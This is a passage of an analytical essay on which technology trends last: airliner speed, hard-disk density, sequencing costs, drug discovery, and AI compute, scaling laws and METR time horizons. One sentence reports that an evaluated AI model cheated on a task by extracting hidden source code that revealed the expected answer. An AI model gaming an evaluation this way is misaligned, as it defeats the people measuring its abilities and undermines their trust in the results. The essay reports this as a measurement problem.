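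Mass production would reduce costs less if it covered only part of the plant. Suppose factory-made parts, with an experience rate of 20%, make up half the cost of the first plant, and construction, with a rate of 2%, makes up the other half. After ten doublings, the parts would cost 11% of their original price, and construction would cost 82%. The whole plant would cost 46% of its original price, an average experience rate of 7.4%, still within the range Tang and colleagues give.

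## Do demand, clear metrics, physical limits and fit with industry explain which trends lasted?

Complexity and unit size help explain why some costs fall faster than others, but they can't explain why transistor counts kept doubling after clock speeds stopped doubling, since both are properties of the same chips. The case histories suggest four other causes: customers paid for each improvement, people measured something customers cared about, physics allowed further improvement, and existing factories could make the next version. Because such causes are easy to find once a trend has lasted, a fair test needs questions that a forecaster could have answered before knowing the outcome.

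### Four questions to ask in advance

- Do customers outside research already buy the current version, and does that income pay for developing the next one?
- If the measured quantity doubled and nothing else changed, would buyers pay clearly more, or get what they want much more cheaply?
- Is the known physical limit of the current method far enough away for the forecast growth to fit below it?
- Could existing factories and suppliers make the next version, mostly with equipment they already know how to build?

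The question about physical limits can be put in numbers:

years of room = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ current value)

Moore made a similar check before his 1965 forecast.

The table applies the four questions to the main cases, each at a date when somebody could have made a forecast.

| Trend and date | Paying buyers | Useful metric | Physical room | Fit with industry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
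| Transistors per chip, 1975 | yes | yes | yes | yes | kept doubling |
| Solar module price, 1980 | a few | mostly | yes | partly | kept falling |
| Clock speed, 2001 | yes | less than before | no | yes | stopped |
| Fusion triple product, 1995 | no | partly | yes | no | flattened |
| Molecular nanotechnology, 1986 | no | none existed | yes | no | never began |

Some of these answers are debatable. Solar modules had few customers in 1980, and much of their later growth depended on subsidies. They turned 8% of sunlight into electricity, far below the theoretical limit of around 30% for a simple silicon cell. Tokamaks in 1995 needed a triple product about six times higher for a power plant, and no known physical law ruled this out.

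All five cases fit the rule that a trend lasts if buyers pay for further improvement and physical limits still allow it. This is to be expected, because the rule comes from those same cases. Aircraft speed, hard disks, DNA sequencing and drug discovery are a harder test of the rule.

### Airliners that stopped getting faster

Aircraft got steadily faster for half a century after the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903. By the late 1950s, many engineers expected supersonic airliners to replace ordinary jets, just as jets were replacing propeller aircraft. In 1959 a British government committee estimated that the market might support 150 to 500 supersonic airliners. Manufacturers built only 14 Concordes for commercial service, according to the consultancy Korn Ferry's article *When Technology Hits a Wall* (2026).

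Ordinary airliners have become slightly slower since the 1960s. MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* gives a cruising speed of 525 knots for the Boeing 707 of that decade and 480 to 510 for the airliners of 2009. Mark Drela, an aeronautics professor at MIT, attributes this mainly to fuel economy. Modern engines get their thrust by moving a lot of air fairly slowly, which works best at lower speeds. The wings of a slower aircraft can also be swept back less, which makes the aircraft lighter and cheaper.

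The 707 already flew close to the speed of sound, which is about 574 knots at cruising height. Drag rises sharply near that speed. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound, but Korn Ferry puts its fuel economy at 16 passenger-miles per gallon, against 50 to 80 for a Boeing 747. It therefore burned three to five times as much fuel per passenger-mile. A return ticket between New York and London cost about $12,000. AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?* reports that the nine Concordes still flying in 2003 were said to at least break even, but a downturn and the expected cost of maintaining a 1960s design ended the service.

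Further gains in speed also became less useful as planes got faster. A flight from New York to London took about seven and a half hours in 1975. Doubling the speed would save at most three and three-quarter hours, and doubling it again would save less than two more. Each doubling saves half as much time as the one before and raises the fuel bill.

A forecaster in 1963 would have had trouble seeing that demand for Concorde was weak, because Pan Am, then a leading American airline, had just reserved six of them. Korn Ferry reports that United and American Airlines have now ordered new supersonic aircraft, but such orders were poor evidence of demand in Concorde's case.

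### Hard disks near a physical limit

A hard disk stores each bit as a tiny magnetised patch, so smaller patches let a disk hold more. Computer History Museum's *HDD areal density reaches 1 terabit/sq. in* records a rise from 2,000 bits per square inch in 1957 to a trillion in 2015, an average of 41% a year. The cost of storage also fell steadily. According to *Patting Myself On The Back* (2017), a DSHR's Blog post by a specialist in long-term data storage, people in early 2011 widely regarded a fall of 30 to 40% a year as a law of nature.

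In *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009), Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of the disk maker Seagate, and Chang Soo Kim forecast that if progress continued at its current pace, a small drive with two disks would hold over 14 terabytes by 2020. They expected it to cost about $40, or less than $3 per terabyte.

Seagate's newest drive in 2026 holds 44 terabytes on ten disks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Seagate begins shipping 44TB hard drives with HAMR tech to data centers*. That is 4.4 terabytes per disk, and each disk has about twice the area of those in Kryder and Kim's forecast for 2020. Tom's Hardware's *Hard drive prices have surged by an average of 46 percent* lists a 24-terabyte drive at $499, or $21 per terabyte. Even at its lowest sale price of $239, the drive cost more than three times as much per terabyte as Kryder and Kim had forecast.

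Physics was a large part of the problem, because a magnetised patch that gets too small can flip by itself and corrupt the data. Manufacturers can choose a material that is harder to flip, but then the drive's own writing head can't flip it either. One solution is to heat the patch for less than a nanosecond while writing. The Computer History Museum's *Heat assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) finally arrives* traces this idea to a patent filed in 1954. Seagate began working on it in the late 1990s, and selected customers first saw samples in 2022.

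Without heating, recording density is limited to about 1,200 gigabits per square inch. Density was 530 in 2009 and, growing at 39% a year, would have reached the limit in two and a half years. A forecaster in 2009 may not have known the limit this precisely, but Kryder knew there was one, because he had presented a paper on recording beyond it years earlier.

Demand is harder to judge. The table uses figures from *Moore's Law Scaling Realities for Storage Components*, a 2017 IBM presentation by Fontana, Decad and Biskeborn. An exabyte is a million terabytes.

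| Hard disks | 2008 | 2012 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density (gigabits per square inch) | 380 | 750 | 1,100 |
| Capacity sold (exabytes) | 125 | 380 | 693 |
| Drives sold (millions) | 540 | 577 | 425 |
| Revenue ($ billions) | 34.0 | 37.5 | 26.8 |
| Revenue per gigabyte | $0.272 | $0.100 | $0.039 |

Customers bought 5.5 times as much storage in 2016 as in 2008 but paid 21% less for it in total. Chen (2015), in *Moore's Law Turns 50*, points out that disk makers had cut their development budgets and workforce because the market for drives in personal computers was shrinking. Chipmakers had an advantage over disk makers because they could use the same improvement in processors, memory and many other products.

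The timing suggests that physical limits started the slowdown. Density grew 39% in 2009 but only 20% in 2010 and 18% in 2011, while revenue stayed at $33 billion or more until 2014. Smaller budgets probably made the slowdown worse, but they came too late to have started it. The floods in Thailand that destroyed 40% of the world's disk manufacturing capacity in late 2011 also came after it had begun.

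Cost per gigabyte improved faster than density. DSHR's Blog (2013) estimates that higher density accounted for about three-quarters of the past fall in cost per byte. But from 2012 to 2016, revenue per gigabyte fell 21% a year while density rose only 10% a year, partly because manufacturers put more disks in each drive. Drives have limited room, so manufacturers can't keep doubling the number of disks.

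### DNA sequencing changed methods

The US National Human Genome Research Institute tracks what it costs to read a human genome at the laboratories it funds. The cost fell from about $95 million in 2001 to $525 in 2022, according to DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs*. On average, it halved every 14 months.

Sequencing costs fell very unevenly. Until late 2007 the laboratories used gradually improved versions of an older method. From January 2008 the figures are based on a new generation of machines, and costs began to fall much faster than Moore's law. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* describes this as a decade of cost reduction in a single year. A genome cost $1,500 by 2016, according to ITIF (2018), an American technology policy institute. The cost then fell to $525 in 2022, halving only every four years, half the pace of Moore's law.

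The new machines did not fit laboratories' existing methods. The most common ones read pieces of 75 to 150 DNA letters, while the old ones had read 500 to 600. To piece together a reliable genome, a laboratory had to read each part about 30 times instead of six. Laboratories also needed new software to match the fragments to a known human genome, which the publicly funded Human Genome Project had already produced at a cost that ITIF puts at $300 million. Sequencing costs therefore fell fastest when laboratories replaced their equipment, although they still relied on cheap computers from another industry.

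NHGRI's figure covers labour, chemicals and part of the cost of the machines, but not most of the work of interpreting the result. The cost of finding out what a patient's genome means has therefore fallen less than the chart suggests. The sequencing company Illumina reached a $200 genome in 2023, but that figure may not be comparable with NHGRI's if it includes fewer of these costs.

### Drug discovery got more expensive

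The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending has halved about every nine years since 1950, according to Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*. That is a hundredfold fall over 60 years, which matches the figure for 1950 to 2010 in an OECD essay by Jack Scannell, who studies the drug industry. He and his colleagues called this trend Eroom's law, reversing the "Moore" in Moore's law.

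New drugs became more expensive while drug companies had rich customers and research tools that improved as fast as computer chips or faster. Anyone who expected drugs to get cheaper because sequencing did would have been wrong.

In 2012, Scannell and his colleagues proposed several causes for the decline. A new drug has to be better than the existing ones, which become very cheap when their patents expire, so each success makes the next one harder. Regulators also tend to add requirements after a drug turns out to be harmful, and rarely remove them. The metric exaggerates the decline if newer drugs are more valuable, because it counts a cure for a fatal disease the same as a slightly better painkiller. But it's hard to believe the average new drug became a hundred times as valuable.

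### Necessary, sufficient or neither?

The table gives the answers for these four cases.

| Trend and date | Paying buyers | Useful metric | Physical room | Fit with industry | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner speed, 1960 | yes | less with each step | no, for ordinary jets | partly | stopped |
| Disk density, 2009 | yes | yes | no | not for the next method | slowed |
| Sequencing cost, 2001 | mostly public money | mostly | yes | no | fell, in bursts |
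| Drugs per research dollar, 1950 | yes | partly | no known limit | yes | got worse |

Paying buyers don't guarantee that a trend will last. Clock speed, disk density and drug discovery all had them, and their trends still ended. Buyers are not strictly necessary either, because fusion's triple product rose 40,000-fold without a single customer for fusion power, and public money paid for much of the early progress in sequencing. These cases are consistent with a weaker claim, that somebody has to keep paying. Customers do this more reliably than governments because they get something useful at every step.

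A metric that is useful to buyers is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trend to last. The fusion triple product was useless to buyers and still rose, while disk density stalled even though it was closely tied to the cost of storage. The metric seems to matter mainly through demand. Airlines, for example, stopped paying for speed when it no longer saved enough time to justify the cost of fuel.

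Almost by definition, a trend can last only if physical limits leave it room to continue, but fusion and molecular nanotechnology show that room is not enough. Progress also tends to slow well before a technology reaches a limit. DSHR's Blog (2020) argues that progress becomes slower and more expensive as the limit gets closer.

Most of these limits applied to a particular method, so progress depended largely on whether a replacement was ready. Chipmakers had CMOS when heat became a problem in the 1980s, and laboratories had new sequencing machines in 2008. Disk makers had to wait decades for heat-assisted recording to work reliably, and supersonic airliners worked but cost too much. Asking whether a cheaper successor already works may be more useful than asking how far away the limit is. But this question came from looking at the outcomes, so it still needs to be tested on other technologies.

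Fit with existing industry is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a trend to last. Sequencing advanced fastest when the field abandoned its old machines. Clock speeds stopped rising even for chips made in some of the best factories in the world. Fit probably makes each step cheaper, but it can keep companies on a method that is nearing its limits. Kryder found that firms tended to invest in the technologies they knew best, which were not necessarily the ones with the most potential.

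Drug discovery had eager buyers and no known physical limit, yet it did not sustain exponential improvement, so demand and physical limits alone don't explain which trends lasted. Of the nine trends, only the number of transistors per chip clearly met all four conditions. It lasted, but one case can't show that the four conditions together are enough.

### Public funding and regulation

Public funding explains some things that the four causes don't. Fusion experiments set records in quick succession while budgets grew, then stopped setting them after governments cut funding. But Britain and France spent about five times their original estimate on Concorde, and no trend towards faster airliners followed. Public funding also can't explain why clock speeds and disk density stalled, because both industries were funded mainly by sales.

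Regulation is a more plausible explanation in aviation. The United States banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of sonic booms, the loud shock waves that supersonic aircraft make. Drela calls the boom problem "pretty much a show-stopper". The ban ruled out many routes, which made it harder to spread development costs over many aircraft. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Concorde could still fly over the Atlantic and attracted few buyers even for that. The ban also gave nobody a reason to make ordinary jets slower.

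There may soon be a better test. On 2 July 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed replacing the ban with a limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot on the boom's pressure at ground level, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) reports that final noise standards are due by June 2027. If airlines can fly supersonic aircraft over land and still don't buy many, that will suggest fuel and ticket prices are the better explanation.

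Technical progress can also shape regulation. The US Department of Transportation justifies the repeal partly by citing flight techniques that stop the boom from reaching the ground. If engineers had found a cheap way to do this in 1975, the ban might not have lasted 50 years.

### How much can nine cases show?

Nine cases are enough to refute a claim that a cause is necessary or sufficient, since one counterexample can do that, but they are far too few to show how much each cause matters. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, and nine cases can't cover even half of them well.

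Chance could also produce a convincing pattern. If a cause's answers matched the outcomes no better than coin tosses would, they would still match at least seven of the nine outcomes 9% of the time. With four such causes, the chance that at least one does this well is 31%, and adding public funding and regulation raises it to 43%. Counting "partly" as yes or no, whichever fits better, raises it further. The cases also aren't independent, since transistor counts and clock speeds come from the same companies. All the cases are either famous or were chosen because they looked likely to break a pattern.

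Hindsight also affects the answers. Kryder and Kim thought flash memory, which stores data on chips, would reach its technical limits before 2020, and they expected disks to stay much cheaper. They were right about the price, as flash still cost about eight times as much per gigabyte in 2016. But flash makers got around the limit by stacking memory cells in layers, and Fontana and colleagues show that flash density rose tenfold from 2008 to 2016 while disk density less than tripled. If these two leading experts had filled in the "physical room" column in 2009, they might well have written yes for disks and no for flash.

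Demand may also result from progress rather than cause it. Cheap transistors made new products possible, and hardly anyone could order a genome when it cost $95 million. A trend that lasts will therefore usually have plenty of buyers by the time anyone studies it, even if something other than demand started it. The American wartime orders described earlier largely avoid this problem, because they hardly depended on price.

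Disk makers now face a similar shock because AI data centres need far more storage. Heise's *WD and Seagate confirm* reports that the two companies had sold nearly all the drives they could make in 2026, and that Seagate was not adding production capacity. Its growth has to come from fitting more data on each drive. Mellor (2026), in *Seagate HAMRing customers*, reports that Seagate's quarterly revenue rose 47% in a year and its gross margin reached a record 52%.

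The best hard drives held about 1.4 terabytes per disk in 2017 and 4.4 in 2026, a rise of about 14% a year. If demand sets the pace of progress, that rate should increase over the next few years. If it stays at 14% despite record profits, physical limits probably matter more than demand.

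## What exactly is growing exponentially in AI?

Anyone with the right instrument can check a processor's transistor count or a hard disk's density, but AI has no such number for how capable the systems are, which is what people most want to know. Several AI trends do look straight on a logarithmic plot. Some measure what developers put into a model, such as computation and money. Others measure what the model can do, using scales that people had to invent.

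### Compute, money and better algorithms

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every five months. Developers could count this compute exactly but rarely publish the figure, so Epoch AI often has to estimate it from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the training run.

Cheaper chips explain only a small part of that growth. Chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year, as described earlier, so a fivefold annual rise in compute requires spending to grow about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49). Epoch AI's direct estimate from 2024 was lower, with the cost of the largest training runs growing 2.4-fold a year since 2016. On either figure, higher spending has contributed more than better chips.

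Developers also learn to train models of the same quality with less compute, a gain called algorithmic efficiency. In 2024, Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of error halves about every eight months, which means efficiency grows nearly threefold a year. Their 95% range for the halving time was 5 to 14 months, or growth of 5.3-fold down to 1.8-fold a year. Multiplying efficiency by compute gives "effective compute", which grows about 15-fold a year on these central estimates.

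Efficiency is much harder to measure than compute because nobody can count it directly, and it may not be a single number. In the 2025 study *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested individual improvements on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain, while earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain from 2012 to 2023. They attributed most of the gap to improvements that help large models far more than small ones. If they are right, some of the apparently steady progress in algorithms depends on developers building bigger models.

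### Why scaling laws need multiplied inputs

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Researchers measure its error as the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. An error of 1.94 means p was typically about one in seven.

Researchers have found that this error falls in a regular way as models grow. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models and fitted this scaling law:

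error = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The first term is a floor that more compute cannot lower, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with ten times the compute can make both N and D about 3.2 times as large.

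The table starts from the best-known model in that study, with 70 billion adjustable values and 1.4 trillion tokens.

| Compute | Error above the floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.247 | 1.94 |
| 10 | 0.175 | 1.86 |
| 100 | 0.124 | 1.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.088 | 1.78 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the remaining error above the floor. The absolute gain therefore shrinks with each step, from 0.072 for the first tenfold increase to 0.036 for the third, and equal absolute gains require ever larger multiples of compute. Halving the error above the floor takes about 100 times as much compute, which would take a little under three years to reach at fivefold growth a year.

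On this measure, exponential growth in compute produces slow, steady improvement. Yet people who used these models noticed very large improvements. No formula converts a drop in error from 1.86 to 1.81 into the ability to fix a program or prove a theorem, so the only way to learn what the added compute has achieved is to test the models on tasks.

### The falling price of a fixed score

The simplest way to measure AI progress is to track the cost of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that this cost has been falling about 13-fold a year, which means it halves every 3.2 months. By comparison, solar module prices fell by about 12% a year.

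Chips again explain only a small part of the fall in price, because a 1.49-fold gain leaves almost ninefold to other causes, such as smaller models, better training and thinner profit margins. In Epoch AI's example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the average.

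The starting point somewhat exaggerates this trend. The trend begins when a model first reaches the score, and that model is often large and expensive. Part of the early fall in price comes from replacing it with a model that is just good enough to reach the same score.

Spending on AI also doesn't necessarily fall when a given score becomes much cheaper to reach, because people tend to buy more advanced capabilities instead. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of AI agents was worth $2,400 at list prices in October 2026, up 62% from September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

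### How METR computes a time horizon

The cost of reaching a fixed score on a test can't show how far the best models have advanced, because every test eventually becomes too easy. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by placing tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure, and METR (2026) gives the formula in a note on its modelling choices.

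1. METR assembles tasks. Until May 2026 it used 228 of them in 79 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a second or so and the longest about 30 hours. A program scores each attempt as a success or a failure.
2. Contractors with about five years' experience attempt the tasks against the clock. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt distorts less. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.
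3. An AI model attempts each task about six to eight times, on its own, with access to software tools.
4. METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and METR fits h and β separately to each model's record. Tasks from large families count for less, so that twenty near-copies of one task can't dominate the fit.

5. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).
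6. METR plots the horizons of the leading models against their release dates on a logarithmic scale. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6. The model then succeeds on 82% of one-hour tasks, 66% of four-hour tasks and 30% of 48-hour tasks. Its horizon is 12 hours if it has to succeed half the time, but only 71 minutes if it has to succeed 80% of the time.

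A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about 12 hours. The model is usually several times faster on the tasks it completes. Its 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and its chance of success can differ widely from one task to another. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

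### From seven months to 3.6

The seven-month doubling time mentioned earlier was METR's first estimate, from March 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) split the record by year and found faster growth in the later years. In January 2026, METR revised its suite, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the plot from that period showed a doubling about every four months. The latest estimate, about 3.6 months, comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) and uses a new suite with much longer tasks.

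| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025, models since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Greenblatt, models of 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| Greenblatt, models of 2025 | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's plot after January 2026 | about 4 months | 8-fold |
| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

Some of this drop comes from the choice of starting date, since the first figure averages over six years and the later ones give more weight to recent models. But Greenblatt's yearly figures avoid that problem and also show growth speeding up, though only a few leading models appear each year. If the doubling time really has halved, the horizon has been growing faster than exponentially, and "the METR trend" could refer to any of several lines with very different slopes.

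### Why the slope is firmer than the hours

Time horizon estimates for individual models are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that its task suite had few very long tasks, and that the human completion times for those were more often guesses. When a model passes most of the suite, few tasks remain to measure its ability. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite at the time.

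Small choices in the analysis can change the estimated horizon a lot. METR tried changing Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the record, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which moved the 50% point to longer tasks. Without them the curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubles. Leaving out the tasks that METR had published cut the 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

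The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than estimated, because tasks whose length METR overestimated are more likely to rank among the longest.

METR sometimes can't settle on a time horizon for a model. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the horizon depended heavily on whether it counted cheating as a failure or a success. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

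The doubling time is much more stable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis including the uncertainty in human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This makes sense because if every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the line shifts upwards with the same slope.

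An error changes the slope of the trend line only if it varies with task length. For example, stronger contractors may have attempted the harder tasks and finished sooner than typical contractors would have. That would make the hard tasks look too short and recent growth too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

### Is each doubling the same size?

Going from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 and going from a million to two million are both doublings of the same thing, but this may not be true of doublings in time horizons. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by Berkeley statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, tests whether it is.

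METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs for it, so going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as much difficulty as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The statisticians instead estimated the difficulty of each of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 models, and fitted the shape of the curve to the data. They found that a 30-minute task in this suite is hardly harder for an AI than a 2-minute one, so the first of those tenfold steps adds much less difficulty than the second. Their model also predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's kind of curve on all twelve measures they tried.

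This affects the middle of the plot most, where models from the time of GPT-4 have horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. A model's horizon could rise quickly through that range without the model improving much.

The reanalysis does not overturn the trend, though. Nguyen and Fithian also gave each model an ability score based on its results across all the tasks, without converting the score into hours. Once rescaled, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. By drawing a straight line through the flat stretch, METR's method seems to measure general ability on the suite rather than the human time given on the axis label.

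This helps explain where the exponential comes from. In a simple version of METR's model, where all AIs share the same β,

h = e^(ability ÷ β)

If ability rises by the same amount each year, h grows exponentially. A chart of the same results could correctly show either a straight line in ability or an exponential curve in hours. Hours are easier to understand, but only if the link between hours and difficulty continues to hold. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it must hold for tasks longer than those they studied.

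Time horizons and their growth rates vary with the test collection. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures models that have to answer without first writing out their reasoning. They can answer questions that take people about three minutes, and this horizon has doubled only about once a year since 2019. *WeirdML Time Horizons* finds a doubling time of about five months on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, but its horizons are nearly four times as long as METR's. Language models estimated the human times for these problems, and there were no real human times to check the estimates against. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles and calls the results "benchmark-specific" summaries that depend on the choice of human baseline and tasks.

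METR reports that AI time horizons have grown exponentially at similar rates in several fields, though the horizons themselves differ greatly in length. This is good evidence that horizons tend to grow exponentially, but there is no evidence that a single horizon or doubling time applies to every field.

### Tasks that need judgement

METR's original tasks all have answers that a program can check. Developers use the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and becomes more likely to repeat the approaches that succeeded. The time horizon therefore measures AI on the kind of task where training works best, and progress there may not carry over to work in which success is hard to define or takes months to confirm.

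The November 2026 update included some tasks of this second kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models rated the quality of philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a similar set of conceptual arguments in September, when it evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before release.

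Models are improving at these tasks too. On test design, newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", whereas the best grade a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". Two grades aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. Forecasters therefore have a precise growth rate for checkable work, but for other work they know only that models are improving.

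### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

Companies can also estimate how often AI succeeds at the tasks their own staff give it. OpenAI published such estimates in *Research acceleration* (November 2026). The table shows the share of research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without human help, according to EconoTimes.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
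| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of jobs watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of jobs writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which jobs they give the agents, so the rise does not measure the change in ability alone. The table understates the progress if researchers assigned harder work as the agents improved, and overstates it if they learned which jobs to keep for themselves.

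Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two reports are compatible, since an agent can complete some tasks that long and still fail at most shorter ones. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), also predicted that overall research would progress more slowly than its measures of agent use.

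In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) took figures like these as evidence against the benchmark trend. He converted models' scores on a general index of AI ability into METR horizons, then compared them with the horizons implied by data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied.

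He records three replies from critics:

- The index may be the wrong measure to convert from.
- Anthropic may simply be far ahead of the other two companies. Naam had little internal data from Anthropic to check this with.
- Some of the tasks that researchers assign may be impossible.

The reply about impossible tasks is stronger than it may seem, because the 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to them. The model in the earlier example has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 71 minutes. If 10% of tasks at every length are impossible for anyone, its 80% horizon drops to 22 minutes. At 15% it drops to 7 minutes, and at 20% no task is short enough for the model to reach 80% success. The 50% horizon falls much less, from 12 hours to 6.6 when 15% of tasks are impossible. A modest share of impossible or badly specified tasks could therefore explain a tenfold gap, though probably not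 one of 33-fold or more on its own.

The choice between 50% and 80% matters for growth as well. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two bands, with each band placed at its geometric middle, gives these rough horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Each curve has only two points, so the fit can't be checked, and the 80% figures are little more than a guess because they lie far below the shortest band. But they agree with Naam's 12 minutes, and they suggest that both sides could be right, with agents quickly getting better at long tasks while still failing at a persistent share of short ones.

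Shorter horizons on real work are consistent with METR's own findings. Its tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and it has found that AI does worse on messier ones. Its contractors also lack an employee's background knowledge, so they take longer to do the same job, which lengthens the benchmark horizons. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of an employee's work. It is weaker evidence that the benchmark trend is wrong, because if benchmark horizons exceed workplace horizons by a constant factor, both have the same doubling time. A few months of data from two companies can't show whether that factor is constant.

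### Counts and chosen scales

The AI trends differ in how much of the number comes from the world and how much from a decision by whoever measures it.

| Series | Change per year | What somebody has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5-fold rise | which models count as leading |
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.5-fold rise | the type of arithmetic |
| Algorithmic efficiency | about 3-fold rise | the level of error and the size of model |
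| Cost of a given score | 13-fold fall | the test and the score |
| Time horizon | about 10-fold rise | the tasks, the people and the success rate |

Compute is measured in physical operations and spending in dollars. They are AI's closest equivalents to transistor counts, and a doubling of compute means the same thing in 2026 as it did in 2020. Algorithmic efficiency and the cost of reaching a given score are also measured in operations and dollars, but only after someone has chosen a fixed level of performance. The time horizon is a statistical estimate in hours, and its exponential form depends on using hours.

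The index Naam started from has even less of a natural unit. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so that models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks. Its points don't stand for hours, dollars or anything else outside the index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models had gained points on such an index about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That is evidence of faster progress, but "twice as fast" holds only if a point near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point further down.

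## Which features of the lasting trends does AI share, and what could stop it?

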